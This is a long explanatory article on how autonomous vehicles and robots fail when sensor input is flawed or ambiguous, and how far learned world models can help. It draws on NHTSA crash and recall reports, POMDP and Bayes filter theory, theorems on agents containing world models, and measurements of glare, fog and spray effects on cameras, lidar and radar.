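# Why autonomous machines fail on flawed or ambiguous sensor input, and how far better world models can help

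## How a machine gets from sensor readings to action

Autonomous machines are vehicles and robots that choose some or all of their movements without a person at the controls. They include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, drones and planetary landers, as well as ordinary cars while driver-assistance software is steering them. Their only direct information about their surroundings comes from sensors: cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves), lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and instruments that track the machine's own motion. Software has to work out from the readings what is there and what to do about it. The *state* is the actual situation around the machine, including whatever the sensors do not show. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one moment. When the observation does not match the state, a machine can do the wrong thing even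 if every component is working.

One proposed remedy is a *world model*, usually learned from data, which predicts what comes next from past observations and the machine's own actions. The idea is that a machine that predicts well should be harder to mislead with one bad image, which is plausible for some kinds of bad image but much less so for others.

Suppose a car is following another vehicle late in the afternoon when the road bends west and low sun washes out the camera image. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers crashes of roughly this sort involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the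 regulator revealed further crashes, and in each of those the system had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These two failures look alike from outside, but memory can help only if the system detected the vehicle before losing track of it.

### From light to steering

A camera pixel can measure light only up to a maximum brightness. In direct sun, many neighbouring pixels reach that maximum together, so the differences between them that form outlines disappear from the image. Perception software, typically a neural network, then turns the remaining image into something like a list of lanes, vehicles and signals, with their positions and speeds. If the machine has several kinds of sensor, *sensor fusion* combines their readings into one estimate.

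The machine can use that estimate to form a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states given all observations and actions so far. Many learned systems instead keep a *latent state*, a compact internal summary that serves a similar purpose without explicit probabilities. The part of the system that selects actions, called the *policy*, then turns the belief or latent state into steering and braking.

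*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated driving in these terms. The observation is a front-camera image and five numbers covering the car's speed, steering angle, rate of turn and previous actions. The action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle and brake. The observation never includes other drivers' exact intentions or the stretches of road hidden from view. Researchers call this *partial observability*, meaning that the observations do not determine the state.

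Some systems skip the middle of this path. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe a two-mode architecture proposed by Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. In the reactive mode, the system estimates the state and computes an action directly, without using the world model. In the other mode, it proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts step by step where they would lead. Deployed systems combine fast and slow processing. Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, uses fast sensor fusion for immediate control and models that handle both images and language for slower deliberation.

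Planning ahead and remembering are separate abilities, though, and the car in the sun needs memory first. Suppose the car is following another vehicle 30 metres ahead, both travelling at 25 metres per second, when the image goes white. A system that reacts only to the current frame receives no sign of the vehicle, and if its perception software classifies white as empty road, it will hold its speed or accelerate. A system that carries a belief forward had good evidence a moment ago of a vehicle 30 metres ahead. Vehicles do not disappear in a moment, so its best estimate is that the vehicle is still there.

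The estimate quickly becomes unreliable. If the lead vehicle can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the gap could have shrunk by 3 metres after one second without sensor readings, by 12 after two and by 27 after three. By then the estimate has to range from an unchanged gap to near contact, and a sensible policy would have slowed the vehicle well before. Memory is therefore useful for perhaps a couple of seconds here. If the system never detected the lead vehicle, it has no specific estimate to carry forward, only a general expectation of traffic at this hour.

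### Four ways in which input leads to wrong action

Glare and occlusion both cause *missing information*. Bright light saturates the sensor, or an object such as a parked van blocks its view, so the observation lacks the relevant fact. Better interpretation of the same frame cannot recover it.

A *corrupted reading* contains the relevant fact in distorted form. Noise shifts a measured distance, and delay makes a correct measurement out of date. If a machine is moving at 25 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, a reading that arrives 0.3 seconds late overstates the distance by 7.5 metres. *Sensor degradation* is any loss of quality in the observation. It can corrupt a reading, as light haze does, or remove the relevant fact from it, as thick fog does.

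An observation can also be clean and still fit several states that call for different actions. This is *ambiguity*. For example, a camera may clearly show that a traffic signal is dark, but the junction may be working as a four-way stop, or a police officer may be directing traffic there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. In this case the system represented its uncertainty, and resolving it caused delays. *Unmodelled ambiguity* is more dangerous because the machine acts as if only one reading were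 possible, so nothing prompts it to slow down or ask.

In the remaining type of failure, *misjudged consequences*, the machine perceives its surroundings correctly but misjudges what will follow. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came upon a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially untraversable flood water and continued at reduced speed. The report's field for the cause is blank, but the natural interpretation is that the software identified the water without working out what water of that depth does to a car. Alternatively, the software may have had a fair idea of the depth but given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road.

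Real failures cannot always be classified as either perception or judgement. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributes this to the cars prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a failure of judgement and the second a failure of perception, and a remedy for one might not help with the other.

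Still, the types differ in where the deciding fact was. With missing information it never reached the machine. With misjudged consequences enough of it did, and the software drew the wrong conclusion. Corrupted readings lie in between. Ambiguity is the odd one, because nothing in the observation is wrong and yet the fact that would settle the matter is somewhere else: in an earlier frame, in the behaviour of other drivers, in a notice from the power company. (Waymo's remedy after the outage was of this last kind, an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts.)

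### How engineers cope without a learned world model

Engineers have long had other defences against bad input. *Redundancy* means using several sensors to cover the same ground, ideally with different weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera and a second camera facing the same way, but radar keeps working because it does not depend on visible light. *Degradation detection* identifies when the sensors are no longer reliable and warns the driver or hands over control. Tesla built such a function when it began moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA is investigating how well it performs. *Operating limits* restrict where and when the machine may run. After the flood incident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather-related controls to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. These measures do not require the car to understand water. The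 last resort is a *safe stop*, but its safety depends on where the machine stops. During the San Francisco outage, videos showed cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order.

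All of these are fairly crude. They reduce the number of bad situations or get the machine out of one, but only redundancy gives it more information about the road ahead. A world model is also supposed to provide such information.

### What a world model is for

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system that takes the current state and a candidate action and gives a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward (a score for how well the task is going). Unlike an ordinary forecast, its prediction depends on the action, so the same model must give different answers for "brake now" and "hold speed". It can run on its own output, step after step, to produce an imagined future, called a rollout. It does not need to reproduce the world in full detail. For the car in the sun, a good model could track the gap to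 the next vehicle and ignore the texture of the asphalt.

The use closest to the running example is *estimating the present*. In Meta AI's summary of LeCun's proposal, one of the world model's two roles is to fill in information about the state that perception has not provided. In the usual cycle, the model predicts the next latent state, a new observation arrives, and the system uses the observation to correct the prediction. The *surprise* is the gap between the model's prediction and what the observation implies. *Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that uses the corrected prediction whenever it has a real observation and the uncorrected one during imagined rollouts, which have no observations.

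The camera delivers a washed-out frame on schedule like any other, and the correction step processes it. If the training data contained few such frames, the correction may pull a good prediction towards an empty road. A world model therefore helps against glare only if training on degraded input has taught it that white frames carry little information and that it should stay close to its own prediction when it receives them.

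The second use is *planning over imagined futures*. The system rolls out several candidate actions and picks the one with the best expected total reward. In the glare, easing off loses a few seconds if the lead vehicle kept its speed and prevents a collision if it braked, so a planner that considers both futures will ease off even though the sensor data does not show which one is real. Planning this way can also help with ambiguity and misjudged consequences if the predictions are right. If the model does not represent the effects of deep water, the planner will confidently choose a route through it. Zidan and colleagues call the general problem model bias, in which errors build up over a long rollout and a policy trained inside the model can learn to exploit them.

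*Generating training or test conditions* needs no world model aboard the vehicle. Waymo (2026) has introduced a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar images for its simulator. One demonstration starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and then switches to generated images. The same method could in principle produce any number of scenes with a low sun. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that one underlying model powers the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. Waymo presents this as a strength, and it may well be, but if the shared model misrepresents how glare affects an image, the same error could appear in both the driving software and its evaluation.

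### Doubt that more data removes, and doubt that it does not

How much any of this can achieve depends on why the machine is uncertain. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, describe the two conventional types of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data or better built-in assumptions reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data themselves, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it. They use the example of a patient who sees several doctors. If every doctor says the case is unclear, the uncertainty is aleatoric; if each gives a firm diagnosis but the diagnoses conflict, it is epistemic.

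For a system that works from single frames, the uncertainty about whether a vehicle stands behind this particular patch of white pixels is aleatoric. Another million hours of washed-out footage would teach it how often there is a vehicle in such cases, but not whether there is one in this case. The uncertainty is irreducible only with these inputs, however. Heiss and colleagues note that when a model predicts house sales from price and floor area, much of the apparent randomness disappears once location is added. Radar could reduce the car's uncertainty in the same way, and so could memory, for a moment. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model, which tracks more hidden variables, can sometimes resolve what another model treats as noise. This is probably the best short argument for world models in this setting. It also shows their limit, since the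 richer model needs some observation, now or earlier, that bears on the hidden variable.

Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't fit its textbook definition neatly. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with a hidden coin. All the training data come from a region where the labels are random however the coin landed. The question concerns another region, where the label is the coin's result. No number of training examples from the first region helps answer the question, but a single observation from the second settles it. If a small share of the training data comes from the second region, more data does reduce the ignorance, but the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that share. Deep water on fast roads looks like a practical instance. A fleet that almost never meets it will learn next to nothing about it from more dry miles, but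 might learn a great deal from a few runs on a flooded test track.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split is too coarse and has confused the field. In any case, it is more useful for a machine on the road to distinguish uncertainties by what would reduce them: more of the same data, data from elsewhere, a model with a longer memory, or only another sensor.

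The machine also needs a way to estimate its own uncertainty. Engineers often train several networks separately and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. But Young proves that under some training regimes this disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty does not change, and in experiments the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude. For example, networks trained on the same dry roads may all make the same prediction about the flooded road.

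## What theory says a predictive model can and cannot recover

By the early 1970s, operations researchers had a mathematical framework for problems like that of the car in the sun. The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes a machine that must act without directly observing the state of the world. It is useful for asking what a world model can add because it separates how the world changes from how the sensors measure it, which are easy to confuse.

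### The decision process and the Bayes filter

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) by its sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

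For the car, T is a model of traffic and O is a model of the camera, including its output when the sun shines into the lens. Pineau (2004) recommends the framework for robots because it can optimise plans that are robust to sensor noise, missing information and occlusion.

The machine keeps its belief b up to date with a procedure called the Bayes filter. In the *predict* step it works out where its last action should have led, before it looks at the new observation:

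predicted(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over all states s

In the *correct* step it applies Bayes' rule. The probability of s′ given the observation is the probability of that observation in s′, times the probability that s′ had beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · predicted(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The older history does not appear because the observation depends only on the latest action and the state it led to.

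Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the others look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a robot that would hit the end of the row stays put. The robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can use the goal's absence to infer that it is probably in the fourth cell because its sensor never misses the goal. A car detector in glare often misses cars, and the filter's beliefs can be badly wrong if O does not account for those misses.

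### Why the belief is enough, and why planning with it is hard

Once the machine has computed its belief correctly, more detail about past observations or actions adds no information about the current state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which concerns planning with language models, proves by induction on the number of steps left that the belief is therefore also enough for choosing actions. With no steps left, there is no reward to collect, so the past cannot matter. If the belief is enough with n steps left, it is also enough with n + 1, because the expected immediate reward and the probability of each possible next observation depend only on the current belief and the action. After that observation, the filter determines the next belief, which is assumed to be enough for the remaining n steps.

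The machine cannot, in general, replace the belief with its single best guess. A car that is 84 per cent sure of an empty road would accelerate on its best guess, and about one time in six it would be accelerating towards another vehicle. A belief also lets the machine judge when to look for more information. A POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do both: easing off the throttle opens the gap and also gives the glare time to pass. (Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that moves forward and finds out from the crash that it was in a dead end.)

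Finding the best plan is much harder than updating the belief. A full plan is a tree that specifies an action now, then another action for each possible observation, and so on. A tree's expected value is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so it plots as a straight line or flat surface over the space of beliefs. The best achievable value is the upper edge of all these surfaces, and exact planning means finding the trees that form it. If there are N trees for the remaining steps, the number of trees with one more step is the number of actions times N raised to the power of the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 trees for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Five steps, which last a sixth of a second at one step per frame and 30 frames a second, have more than 2 billion.

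Most of these trees are never the best choice, so planners can discard them. Smallwood and Sondik devised a method that avoids building the full list, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that its running time is still exponential in the worst case. They add that an algorithm that always ran in time polynomial in the size of the problem and its solution would prove that NP = RP. This would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a vast class of problems that look intractable, which few computer scientists expect.

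Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that for large problems even the belief is too big to compute or store, but they report that an approximate belief can often stay fairly close to the true one. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats a learned latent state as such an approximation, limited by the model's capacity and training data. On that view, a world model with memory is a rough Bayes filter that must learn both T and O from examples. If it learns T well but O badly, it can fail in a way that is easy to calculate.

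### A detector in glare

Suppose a machine believes with probability 0.9 that a car is ahead when the sun hits its camera. For each frame, a detector outputs either "car" or "nothing". On an empty road, it outputs "nothing" with probability 0.98. When a car is there, it outputs "nothing" with probability 0.02 in clear air and 0.7 in glare. These numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no car arrives or leaves, so the predict step leaves the belief unchanged.

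Suppose needless braking has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 100. If p is the estimated probability that a car is ahead, the expected loss is 1 − p for braking and 100p for holding speed. The machine should therefore brake whenever p is above 1/101, which means it should treat the road as empty only when that is at least about 99% likely.

Now the detector outputs "nothing". If the filter's observation function includes the glare, a car has weight 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and an empty road has weight 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, so the belief that there is a car becomes 0.63 / 0.728, or 0.87. If the filter uses the clear-air figure, the weight for a car is only 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and the belief drops to 0.16, which is still high enough to brake. After a second "nothing" the belief is 0.004, and the self-driving car stops braking a fifteenth of a second after the glare began.

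Both filters use the same correct model of traffic and differ only in how they model the camera. The failing filter is a numerical example of unmodelled ambiguity. A reading of "nothing" could mean an empty road or a blinded detector, and the filter leaves out the second possibility. A world model therefore has to cover the sensor as well as the scene.

Including the glare is not enough either. The standard POMDP makes each observation depend only on the action and the resulting state, so if the state only records whether a car is there, the filter counts every frame as independent evidence. Each "nothing" reading then multiplies the odds of a car by 0.7/0.98, or 5/7. The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall below 1 to 100 after 21 frames, or 0.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. But sun that blinds the camera in one frame usually blinds it in the next. If the glare causes the same error in every frame,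 the later frames add no evidence to the first, and the probability of a car should stay at 0.87.

| Filter's treatment of the glare | Belief after 1 frame | After 2 | After 10 | After 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the model | 0.16 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| In the model, frames independent | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| In the model, one shared error | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

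The fix is to expand the state to include whether the detector is blinded as well as whether a car is there, so that the filter maintains a joint belief about both. Real glare flickers, so the detector's errors are probably correlated but not identical, and the correct probability after 21 frames lies between 0.008 and 0.87. The result therefore depends heavily on how correlated the errors are assumed to be. That assumption may be easy to get wrong when a model is trained mostly on clear footage, which contains few long runs of shared error.

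Even if the filter assigns glare a probability of only 0.1, the probability of "nothing" with a car there is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.088, and the belief that a car is there after one frame is 0.45 instead of 0.16. An unexpected "nothing" is then evidence that the detector may have missed a car, as well as evidence that the road may be empty.

If the road is empty, however, a filter that holds its belief at 0.87 will keep the car slowing for a vehicle that does not exist. The filter makes the car suitably cautious, but only a better view or another sensor can show whether the caution was necessary.

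### How prediction without sight decays

The machine has to estimate not only whether a car is there but also where it is. While the correct step has almost no useful sensor data, the position estimate depends on prediction alone.

Suppose the model predicts that the lead car will hold its speed, but the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. The error in its predicted position is half the braking rate times the square of the elapsed time, so the error grows from 1 metre after one second to 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. If the gap was 30 metres and the following car never reacts, the two cars collide after about five and a half seconds, at a closing speed of 11 metres per second.

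A better world model can predict more of the lead car's braking. If the car's brake lights were on before the glare, or there was a queue further ahead, a good model would have predicted some deceleration. But the position error grows with the square of time, so halving the unpredicted braking less than doubles the time before the error reaches a given size. Cutting it from 2 to 1 metre per second squared delays a 4-metre error from 2 seconds to 2.8.

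A proper belief spreads out as the range of possible positions grows, so the machine can also reasonably estimate how quickly it is losing track. If the machine stays blind long enough, the last sighting no longer affects the belief, which settles at the model's general prediction for traffic.

### What no amount of processing can add

Information theory gives a more general limit. The *mutual information* between two quantities measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. According to the data-processing inequality, if a machine computes some output Z from its whole record of observations and actions H, then Z cannot carry more information about the state S than H did:

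I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; H)

Z can be a sharpened image, a latent state or a predicted video of the next ten seconds. Prior knowledge still matters because it affects how much uncertainty the record has to reduce. A model that has learned how vehicles behave starts from a better prior than one that hasn't. But if neither the prior nor the record distinguishes a road with a car from a road without one, no later processing can. A generative model that fills the white patch with plausible asphalt produces a picture of a typical road, even though the actual road may have a lorry on it.

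In the detector example, a prior of 0.9 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a car is there. One detector output removes an average of 0.38 bits in clear air and 0.04 bits in glare.

However, the detector's "nothing" is already a processed output, and the inequality limits only the processing after it. Unless glare has saturated the raw pixels, they may still contain a faint outline that the detector missed, and retraining it on hazy images could make that outline detectable. A crash report that records only "vehicle not detected" does not show whether the pixels contained such an outline.

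The number of bits a sensor supplies is also only a loose guide to its usefulness. In clear air a single "nothing" reading carries a lot of information but changes no decision, because the belief of 0.16 is still far above the braking threshold. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) therefore considers the sensor and the task together. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it derives an upper limit on a machine's average reward from two quantities: the best average reward the machine could get while ignoring its sensors, and the amount of information the sensors supply. In a one-step task where the best blind action succeeds half the time, the formula (in its version for ordinary mutual information) limits the success rate to about 0.61 with a sensor that supplies 0.04 bits and to 0.84 with one that supplies 0.38 bits.

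The bound holds for any policy, regardless of how it was trained or how much computation it uses. It also holds for tasks with many steps, where the policy may use its entire history of observations, so even a world model with perfect memory cannot exceed it. Majumdar and colleagues open with the dispute between Tesla's camera-only approach and Waymo's use of many sensors, and ask whether using cameras alone imposes a minimum collision rate. They do not calculate such a rate, and their examples are much smaller: a robot near lava, a robot catching a ball, and obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor.

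In the lava problem, a robot must reach a goal without falling into lava, and it can earn at most 5 points over five steps. The sequence left, right, right leads to the goal from every starting position, and a robot that follows it without using its sensor earns 3.425 points on average. With a sensor that outputs random positions, the calculated upper limit is 3.5. The useless sensor hardly matters here because the same plan works wherever the robot starts. Slowing down in glare is attractive for much the same reason, at least when nobody is close behind.

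To compute such a ceiling, an engineer needs an accurate description of the sensor, O. A ceiling calculated from clear-air figures would be far too optimistic in glare.

### Why a capable agent should contain a model

None of this proves that a machine needs a predictive model, since it might learn good reactions directly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind are the strongest formal counterargument so far.

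*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that must keep performing well when its environment changes. Each change is an *intervention*, which forces a variable to a new value or transforms it, for instance by adding noise to an input. The agent's *regret* is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. The paper proves that if an agent has no regret under a large enough set of interventions, its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything relevant to its reward. If the regret is small, the agent's choices determine an approximation, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

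The proof infers the model from how the agent's choices change when its environment changes. For example, an agent might brake when a car is likely and otherwise hold its speed. As the probability that cars are removed from its environment gradually rises, its best action eventually switches from braking to holding speed. At the switching point the two actions are equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these switching points determine the whole model.

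In one of the paper's examples, the thing the agent must identify causes the features it sees, much as a vehicle causes a pattern of pixels. An agent that copes with changes to both the thing and its features must have learned this causal link as well as the correlation. The glare calculation likewise showed that robustness to bad sensor input requires knowing how states produce observations.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including the loss of some of its own inputs. It is also told which intervention has occurred, so a car would be told about glare, for example. (This strengthens the result, because any knowledge the agent needs when it is told about the intervention is also needed when it isn't.) A more serious limitation for driving is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. That suits a classifier,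 but a car's braking affects what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that decisions affect the environment.

The other theorem replaces changing environments with changing goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals in a fixed environment. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals: try an action n times and have it produce a certain result at most k times, or more than k times. An agent that is good at both will choose whichever is likelier. As k rises its choice flips, and the point where it flips reveals the probability of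 the result. They recover a transition probability P in this way with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, a transition with probability 0.5 comes out to within 0.075. One with probability 0.01 comes out to within 0.015, so the permitted error is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues draw the general conclusion that an imperfect agent need not have learned rare transitions. This is awkward for safety, as many of the transitions that lead to crashes are rare.

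They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n. However, they prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, so Brooks may be right about pure reflexes.

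This theorem assumes that the agent observes the state fully and chooses without randomness, and that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. It must also be possible to get from every state to every other. Driving violates most of these conditions, including the last, since a wrecked car cannot return to the road. The assumption of full observation matters most here, and Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent with only partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables.

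### Extensions to agents that cannot see everything

Two papers from 2026 address that gap, and they support rather different conclusions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only partly. Recovery still works, with a somewhat larger error, as long as the agent achieves more than half of what the best agent could.

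As Cifuentes says, this result is "somewhat counterintuitive". It holds even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent is effectively blind. This is possible because the goals refer to true states. Since nothing penalises delay, the best strategy is to choose between the two goals at the start and then move at random, which eventually visits every state. The agent needs the right probabilities for the opening choice, but it never has to work out where it is or know that it has achieved its goal. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and adds that a time penalty might make the theorem false. This extension is therefore of little use for a car in traffic, where delay carries a severe penalty.

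*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) is the more relevant extension. It defines the tests in terms of observations, so the agent bets on whether its sensors will show a particular result after a particular sequence of actions. It requires only low average regret, whereas the earlier theorems required good performance on every goal. An agent with low average regret must place most of its bets correctly when the odds are clearly uneven, so it must contain some mechanism that predicts future observations.

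Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs memory, and the example of the car in the sun shows why. Two histories can end in the same white frame. In one, a vehicle was visible a second earlier, and in the other the road was empty. The system must bet on whether a vehicle will be visible when the glare clears, which has a probability of 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second. A system that reacts only to the current frame must bet the same way in both cases. However it mixes its bets, its success rate averages 0.5 over the two histories, which is 37.5 per cent below the best possible rate of 0.8. It can reduce this regret only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

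Bets at even odds reveal only which outcome the agent considers more likely. An agent that bets a vehicle is present may assign that a probability of 0.87 or 0.55, and Nayebi constructs environments in which no set of even bets could distinguish such cases. Bets at many different odds do reveal the probabilities. Braking is a bet at uneven odds. With a penalty of 1 for braking needlessly and 100 for failing to brake for a vehicle, the agent should brake if its probability is above about 0.01. Under Nayebi's bound, even perfect betting at ten evenly spaced odds fixes the probabilities only to within a typical error of 0.05, five times the braking threshold.

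These theorems all show that an agent that performs well on a broad enough range of tasks must contain a predictive model. They do not imply that adding a world model to a system will make it competent. A network trained without an explicit world model must already contain an implicit one if it is good enough, so the theorems do not settle whether an explicit one is better. Richens and colleagues think the theorems favour building the model explicitly, because if a system has to learn one anyway, engineers may as well work on it directly. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about engineering convenience. Richens and Everitt do prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under changed conditions, but they assume the model is already accurate and do not address how much computation planning takes.

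Readers could also apply the theorems to the wrong kind of system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators alike. The theorems concern the probabilities of what follows an action, and a system that generates convincing video of traffic may still get these wrong.

Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations its tasks never test. An agent that drives very well on clear days must have a good model of clear days. But if nobody has trained or tested it on long stretches of glare, its model can treat a white camera frame as an empty road without contradicting any of these theorems.

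## Laboratory and simulator tests of degraded input

The glare calculation above used invented figures for how often a blinded detector misses a car. Engineers can measure such figures, which describe the sensor (the O of the Bayes filter), by placing real sensors in fog, rain or low sun. They can also test the software by deliberately damaging recorded or simulated input and measuring how much its performance drops.

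### What light, fog and water do to a sensor

Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels and also cause lens flare, in which light bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens or scatters off dirt and lands on the wrong parts of the sensor. Flare appears as streaks, spots and haze that can cover objects some distance from the sun in the image. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Willems and colleagues, 2026) reports that flare can hide road users and cause false detections. Scratches and accumulated dust make flare worse, so it becomes more of a problem as a vehicle ages.

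Sunlight can also overexpose part of an image when the sun itself is out of frame. For *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a test car drove 20 to 30 metres behind another vehicle on a wet airstrip. In some images, sunlight hitting the camera or reflecting off the wet surface overexposed one area and hid the vehicle ahead. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) notes that an overexposed patch can also hide lane markings, which may lead a car to steer the wrong way.

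Lidar supplies its own light, but fog interferes with it twice. Droplets reflect part of each pulse straight back, so the sensor registers points in empty air. They also scatter away much of the remaining light, which weakens the echo from the real object. The size of this loss follows from the definition of visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic set of driving scenes in graded fog, uses the standard one: the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5 per cent of its value in clear air. Light weakens exponentially with distance, so if the visibility is V, the share that survives a one-way trip of R metres is

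0.05^(R/V)

A lidar pulse has to travel out and back, which doubles the exponent. For a car 50 metres ahead, about 16 per cent of the light survives the round trip in *FogDrive*'s light fog, where V is 165 metres, but only 0.25 per cent in its dense fog, where V is 50 metres. (This assumes that fog weakens the lidar's infrared light about as much as visible light, and it leaves out the losses that also occur in clear air.)

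*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) found range errors that grew with distance and shrank with better visibility and more reflective targets. Sensors differ greatly, though, in how readily they register the fog itself. In the outdoor measurements of *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2022), one lidar began to return false echoes from the air when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, well above the 1,000 metres below which meteorologists call it fog. Another did so below 800 metres, and a third returned almost no false echoes.

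According to *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025), rain and snow scatter false echoes at random, while dense fog often concentrates them in a "wall" at the edge of the cloud, which software could more easily mistake for a solid object. Road spray can cause a false detection and a missed one at the same moment. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) measured the spray cloud behind a vehicle on a wet road at 13.5 metres long at 60 km/h and 22 metres at 100 km/h. A car following 30 metres behind at the higher speed would have the edge of the spray cloud 8 metres in front of it and the vehicle on the far side. In the tests, lidar detectors reported objects inside the spray that did not exist and missed real ones because the spray blocked the sensor.

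Radar largely avoids the fog problem because its wavelength is much longer than fog droplets are wide. Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and *FogDrive* gives the size of fog droplets as roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the waves pass almost undisturbed. Lidar's wavelengths are only 0.9 to 1.6 thousandths of a millimetre, so fog disturbs its light much more. *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that sun glint does not affect radar either. Radar's advantage is probably smaller in spray and heavy rain. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) puts most spray droplets between 0.2 and 6 millimetres, a range that includes radar's wavelength.

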